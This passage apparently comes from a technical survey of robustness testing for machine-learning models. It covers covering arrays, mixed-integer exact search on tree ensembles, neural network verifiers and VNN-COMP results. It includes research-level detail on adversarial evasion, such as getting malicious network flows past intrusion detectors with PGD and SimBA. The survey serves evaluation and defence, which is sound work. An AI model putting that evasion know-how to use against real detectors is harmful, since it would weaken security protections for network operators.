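| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 98.4 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WRN-28-10 | 94.7 | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast |
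| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2 | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6 | Darkening, video errors, blur, overexposure |
| Pairs of Quora questions | RoBERTa | 91.2 | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation |

They report an aggregate error of less than 7% and a saving of 60% to 80% in model calls. Part of the saving comes from ending a test early once its accuracy has settled. This raised the saving to as much as 83% on one benchmark but left it at 58% on the Quora questions.

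The errors for some settings are larger than the aggregate error. Over 90% of the estimates for the 216 three-change settings were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. But the forest had seen 91 of those settings in training, so the estimates for as many as 21 of the 125 new ones, or 17%, could be off by more than 10 points.

Arif and colleagues also averaged the results over regions of settings. Their largest reported error for the harshest region, where all three changes are at level 3 or above, is 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. The forest probably overestimates accuracy there. Decision trees predict averages of their training results, so the forest can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one in its training data, which included only one or two changes at a time.

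Small combinations were still good training data. When Arif and colleagues trained the forest on the same number of tests drawn at random from all the combinations, its predictions were worse. Adding some three-way tests improved the predictions, and they recommend adding them when a tester suspects that three changes interact.

The reported accuracy may slightly overstate what a tester would get, because the team chose the forest's settings using some real three-way results, which a tester who has run only tests of one and two changes wouldn't have. The 216 tests also don't cover different orders of the same changes, although order affected the composite attacks described earlier. Including every order would give 916 tests.

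TestifAI's main limitation for adversarial testing is that it estimates average accuracy, while robust accuracy depends on the worst case for each input. If ten settings each cause a model to misclassify a different one of ten images, average accuracy is 90%, but robust accuracy is zero because every image is misclassified under one of the settings. Arif and colleagues say the tool isn't suitable for gradient-based attacks, which have no natural severity levels.

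Heavy combinations can also make an image unrecognisable, and then a wrong answer shouldn't count against the model. TestifAI can predict a measure of image quality the same way it predicts accuracy, so testers can exclude the worst settings. But some images with equal quality scores were recognisable and others weren't, so a person still has to choose the cut-off.

### Combining a covering array with a search

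A tester can also use a covering array to find good starting points for a search. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) does this in a driving simulator. A self-driving car travels down a street between parked cars while a pedestrian steps out, crosses in front of it and turns back. A neural network detects cars and people in the camera image, and a simple controller brakes or steers.

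The scene has 16 settings. Thirteen are discrete: the colours and models of five other cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The other three are continuous: the starting position of the self-driving car, the position of one parked car and the pedestrian's speed. Dividing each continuous setting into four levels gives 31.25 billion combinations. An array of 47 simulations covers all 2,562 pairs of values from two different settings.

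Collisions were easy to find because the controller was simple. Tuncali and colleagues therefore looked for borderline cases, such as near misses and collisions at very low speed, which show where safe behaviour ends. They ran the simulations in the array and picked those closest to that border. They then kept the discrete settings fixed and used simulated annealing, an optimisation method, to adjust the three continuous ones.

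In one simulation from the array, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the self-driving car steered around it and avoided a crash. The optimiser then changed the positions and the pedestrian's speed until the same kind of detection error led to a rear-end collision. The array had already found a dangerous combination of discrete settings.

Each method ran for 20 trials of 200 simulations. The array followed by simulated annealing came closest to the border on average. The array followed by random values for the continuous settings came second, and random values for all 16 settings came last. The combined method can still miss failures that need three or more particular discrete settings, because the array is only guaranteed to cover pairs and the optimiser never changes a colour, a car model or the fog.

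## Exact search and what it shows about simpler tests

*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that an exact search either finds a failure within the perturbation budget or proves that none exists. When the search finishes, it can therefore reveal failures that a simpler test of the same model missed.

### Turning a tree ensemble into a mixed-integer program

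A decision tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so an exact search has a finite number of cases to check, though usually far too many to try one by one.

Kantchelian and colleagues describe these cases with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A general-purpose solver then looks for the solution that changes the input least.

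The paper's worked example is a single tree with three conditions and four leaves. The tree below has the same shape, but its numbers are chosen so that the model answers incorrectly only when both features are perturbed together. The original input is a = 0, b = 1, and the model answers correctly as long as the score is above zero.

```
if a < 2:
    if a < 1:  score = 2       # leaf 1
    else:      score = 1       # leaf 2
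else:
    if b < 3:  score = 3       # leaf 3
    else:      score = −1      # leaf 4
```

The original input ends at leaf 1. Changing b alone leaves it there, and changing a alone leads to leaf 2 or 3, so a single-feature sweep misses the failure at leaf 4. A coordinate search also misses it, because after the search sets a between 1 and 2, which lowers the score to 1, no single change lowers the score further.

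The program has one variable for each condition and one for each leaf. The variable p₁ is 1 if a < 1, p₂ is 1 if a < 2, and p₃ is 1 if b < 3; each is 0 otherwise. Of the leaf variables l₁ to l₄, the one for the leaf the input reaches is 1 and the rest are 0.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | If a is below 1, it is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
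| l₁ + l₂ = p₂ | Leaves 1 and 2 require a < 2, and the others require a ≥ 2 |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | Leaf 1 requires a < 1, and leaf 2 requires a ≥ 1 |
| l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄ | Leaf 3 requires b < 3, and leaf 4 requires b ≥ 3 |
| 2l₁ + l₂ + 3l₃ − l₄ ≤ 0 | The model's answer changes |

Only l₄ = 1 satisfies the last line. The other constraints then force p₁, p₂ and p₃ to be 0, so a must be at least 2 and b at least 3. The nearest failure is a = 2, b = 3.

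The solver also needs a formula for the size of the change. Under L1, moving a adds 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many thresholds it crosses, and moving b past its threshold adds 2. The total is 4 − p₁ − p₂ − 2p₃, which is 4 for the failure at leaf 4. Under L-infinity, the program minimises the larger of the two changes, which is 2.

To test a fixed budget, the tester rules out values beyond it. With an L-infinity budget of 1.5, a can't reach 2, so p₂ must be 1 and l₄ must be 0. No solution remains, which proves the model is safe within that budget. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this yes-or-no question is potentially much easier than finding the smallest harmful change.

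In an ensemble, each tree adds its own leaf variables and constraints, and trees that use the same condition share its variable. The last constraint adds up the scores of all the trees. Testers can also add rules that tie features together, such as that a card has exactly one type.

### Why the search can take very long

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even to decide whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive score. Their proof converts 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

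For a puzzle with 13 clauses, the ensemble has 13 trees, one per clause. Each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false. The total score is 13 if every clause is true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 otherwise, so any input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

No known method solves all such problems quickly, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the model. But the problem may be much easier for a particular trained ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues found the smallest harmful changes for a boosted model of 1,000 trees with a depth of 4. For another model with the same number of trees but a depth of 6, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that finding one adversarial example can take up to an hour, depending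 on the model's size.

### Hardening against changes to a few pixels

The model that the solver couldn't finish analyzing was an attempt to make boosted trees more robust. Kantchelian and colleagues trained it to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. In each of 1,000 training rounds, a fast coordinate search altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of 11,876 training images. They trained the next tree on the original and altered images together.

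The model's ordinary test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original boosted trees. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any of the seven other models tested. But the smallest changes that fooled it, measured in L1, L2 and L-infinity, were significantly smaller than those that fooled the original trees. A tester who counted only changed pixels would have seen an improvement and missed the new weakness.

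The hardened model's weakness under the other norms is more certain than its improvement in pixel count. The solver didn't finish on this model, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack it had found after an hour. The true smallest changes may be smaller than those reported, which would reduce the gain in pixel count and make the losses under the other norms worse.

Chen and colleagues avoided this trade-off with a different training method, which chooses each threshold on the assumption that nearby training examples may end up on whichever side does more harm. On average over four data sets, the smallest L-infinity change that fooled their boosted trees was 2.78 times as large as with ordinary training. In a test on Twitter spam, a version that accounted for the attacker's cost of changing each feature also improved robustness under L1 and L2.

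### Checking coordinate search on intrusion detectors

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used exact search to check whether coordinate searches had missed joint failures. The models were a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer, all trained to detect attacks in network traffic. Each record uses 82 features to describe one flow, an exchange between two computers. The attacker can change 42 of these features, mainly the sizes and timing of packets. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 lets a typical feature roughly double, and a budget of 0.5 lets it grow about fivefold.

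The first coordinate search, SimBA, tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it could miss a narrow failing interval between them. A second, tree-aware search also tried values just below and above the model's thresholds. Zaro then solved the mixed-integer program for up to 200 flows per attack type. The table shows the percentage of malicious flows detected, averaged over five random seeds. All models had a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

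| Search | Flows per seed | Forest, 0.2 | XGBoost, 0.2 | Forest, 0.5 | XGBoost, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 14,642 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SimBA | 2,253 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Tree-aware search | 1,032 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Exact search, at least | Up to 1,032 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Exact search, at most | Up to 1,032 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

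The exact search found 55 evasions in all and left 49 flows undecided. It either ran out of time on these flows or found a solution that didn't evade the real model. The "at least" row counts undecided flows as evasions, and the "at most" row counts them as detected.

The coordinate searches therefore missed almost nothing on these trees. In three columns, detection is slightly lower under the tree-aware search than the exact minimum. This would be impossible if both used the same flows and rules, so the samples or rules must have differed a little, and gaps of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

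However, there were very few failures to find. Random signs, which push each feature up or down by the full budget at random, gave results at most 1.2 points above the exact minimum. On trees this robust, even a test that finds nothing looks accurate, so the agreement is weak evidence of how coordinate search would do on a more vulnerable ensemble. It doesn't support single-feature sweeps either, because both coordinate searches kept their useful changes. Zaro did not test a sweep that resets each feature.

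Zaro suspects that the trees were robust because many of their conditions use features outside the attacker's control, but did not check this. XGBoost was far more vulnerable in Rajhans and Khawarey's tests, which used other traffic data and attacks that ignored the rules between features.

The neural networks were much easier to break. The next table shows detection in percent at a budget of 0.5.

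| Search | Flows per seed | 1D-CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 14,642 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| PGD on a substitute network | 14,642 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| White-box PGD | 14,642 | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| SimBA | 2,253 | 18.7 | 66.7 |

Both direct attacks got about four in five malicious flows past the 1D-CNN, although a tester who tried only random directions would have called it robust. SimBA's small lead over PGD on this network could be due to its smaller sample, especially as SimBA's result ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across the five seeds. There was no exact search for the neural networks, so their true robustness may be lower.

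Zaro checked the altered flows against eight formulas, such as bytes per second = total bytes / duration. On average, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a formula that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and budget. Zaro then repeated the gradient attacks and SimBA, recomputing the dependent features after every step. At a budget of 0.5, detection under SimBA changed from 18.7% to 20.7% for the 1D-CNN, from 66.7% to 65.6% for the transformer, and by 0.1 points for the trees. None of these differences was statistically significant.

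The exact search enforced whole numbers and the order of minimum, mean and maximum, but not the eight formulas. Adding the formulas could only rule out evasions within the same budget, so the minimum detection rates would still hold.

Even a proof of robustness covers only the changes that the threat model allows. Zaro's main question was whether robustness to altered versions of known attacks predicts detection of new ones. To test this, the study retrained each model without one of six attack types and measured how often the model detected that type.

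| Model | Lowest detection of altered known attacks, budget up to 0.2 (%) | Average detection of an unseen attack type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 |

On a second data set, XGBoost scored 99.1% and 71.0% on these two measures. The gap was again smallest for the random forest (99.8% and 83.3%) and largest for the 1D-CNN (96.3% and 28.5%).

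### Exact and bounding verifiers for neural networks

Verifiers are programs that try to prove a neural network's robustness. Many handle networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If z keeps the same sign for every perturbation within the budget, the unit is stable and behaves linearly. If z can change sign, an exact verifier has to consider the unit both on and off.

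*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes MIPVerify, which formulates exact search as a mixed-integer program. MIPVerify's running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units because each can be on or off, so 20 of them have about a million possible patterns.

Bounding verifiers are faster because they calculate only a range for each unit. Suppose x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a network computes

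u = max(0, x), v = max(0, −x), score = 1.5 − u − v.

Both u and v range from 0 to 1, so a simple bounding verifier computes a lower bound of −0.5 on the score and certifies nothing. But u and v can't both be 1 for the same x, and the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because it includes combinations that can't occur, which is a different problem from that of a sweep, which ignores possible combinations.

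Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is at least 0, then v is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, then u is 0 and the score is again at least 0.5, so the network is safe in both cases. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that the leading verifiers combine these steps in a method called branch and bound. It calculates bounds, splits the cases that remain unclear and repeats. The method is exact if given enough time.

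If a bounding verifier can't certify an input, that doesn't prove a failure exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that networks trained against PGD often do well under exact verification, while common bounding verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. Certified training makes proofs easier by including such bounds in the training loss, but Melis and colleagues note that this often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

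### What verifiers can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 verifiers did on shared hardware. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A question counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Task | Network parameters | Input features | Questions | Solved (%) |
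|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet images, VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 100 |

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The transformers are tiny and had a budget of only 1/255, yet nearly 40% of their questions went unsolved. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the same verifier had solved 62.5% of the transformer questions, so there was no progress on this task in a year. VGG16 is very large, but the competition included only 18 questions about it, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change. These percentages don't measure robust accuracy, because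 the organisers of several tasks had removed images that were easy to verify.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The competition had little chance of catching a false proof there, because the task excluded most images with known failures. Judges marked ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as incorrect.

Verifying exactly how a network handles changes to a few pixels is also becoming practical. A 28-by-28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. Verifiers avoid checking each set by proving safety for larger groups of pixels. A proof that lets 100 pixels change freely covers all 161,700 sets of three among them. A covering design, a relative of the covering array, chooses the groups so that every set of three appears in at least one. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) reports running up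 to 75,000 such checks per image on networks with 1,400 to 8,448 units. Without the paper's speed-up method, ten images took between about 50 minutes and two and a half hours per network. The bounding verifiers proved between 13% and 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the type of bounds.

### Bracketing robust accuracy

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true robust accuracy lies between the share of images proved safe and that share plus the share left undecided. All figures are percentages, and perturbation budgets use the L-infinity norm.

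| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved safe | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
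| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

At 8/255, the ranges are narrow enough to use in place of a single estimate, but at 2/255 they overlap too much to tell which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. More computing time could narrow the ranges from either side, by finding new proofs or new failures. All six networks had certified training, and at 8/255 they classify fewer than 60% of unaltered images correctly.

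### How much a gradient attack misses

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then a bounding verifier, without splitting. Its results show how many known failures a plain gradient attack finds.

| Task | Failures found by SuperSimple | Most found by any verifier | Questions that verifier left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 29 | 29 | 0 |
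| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 35 | 39 | 22 |
| Failures hidden from gradient attacks | 0 | 45 | 1 |

In the first two tasks, the best verifiers settled every question and confirmed that PGD had found every failure. In the aircraft task, PGD missed 9 of 47 failures, even though those networks have only five input features. The last task is artificial because it was built to contain failures that PGD would struggle to find. A tester who relied on PGD alone would have found none of them, though the task doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary networks.
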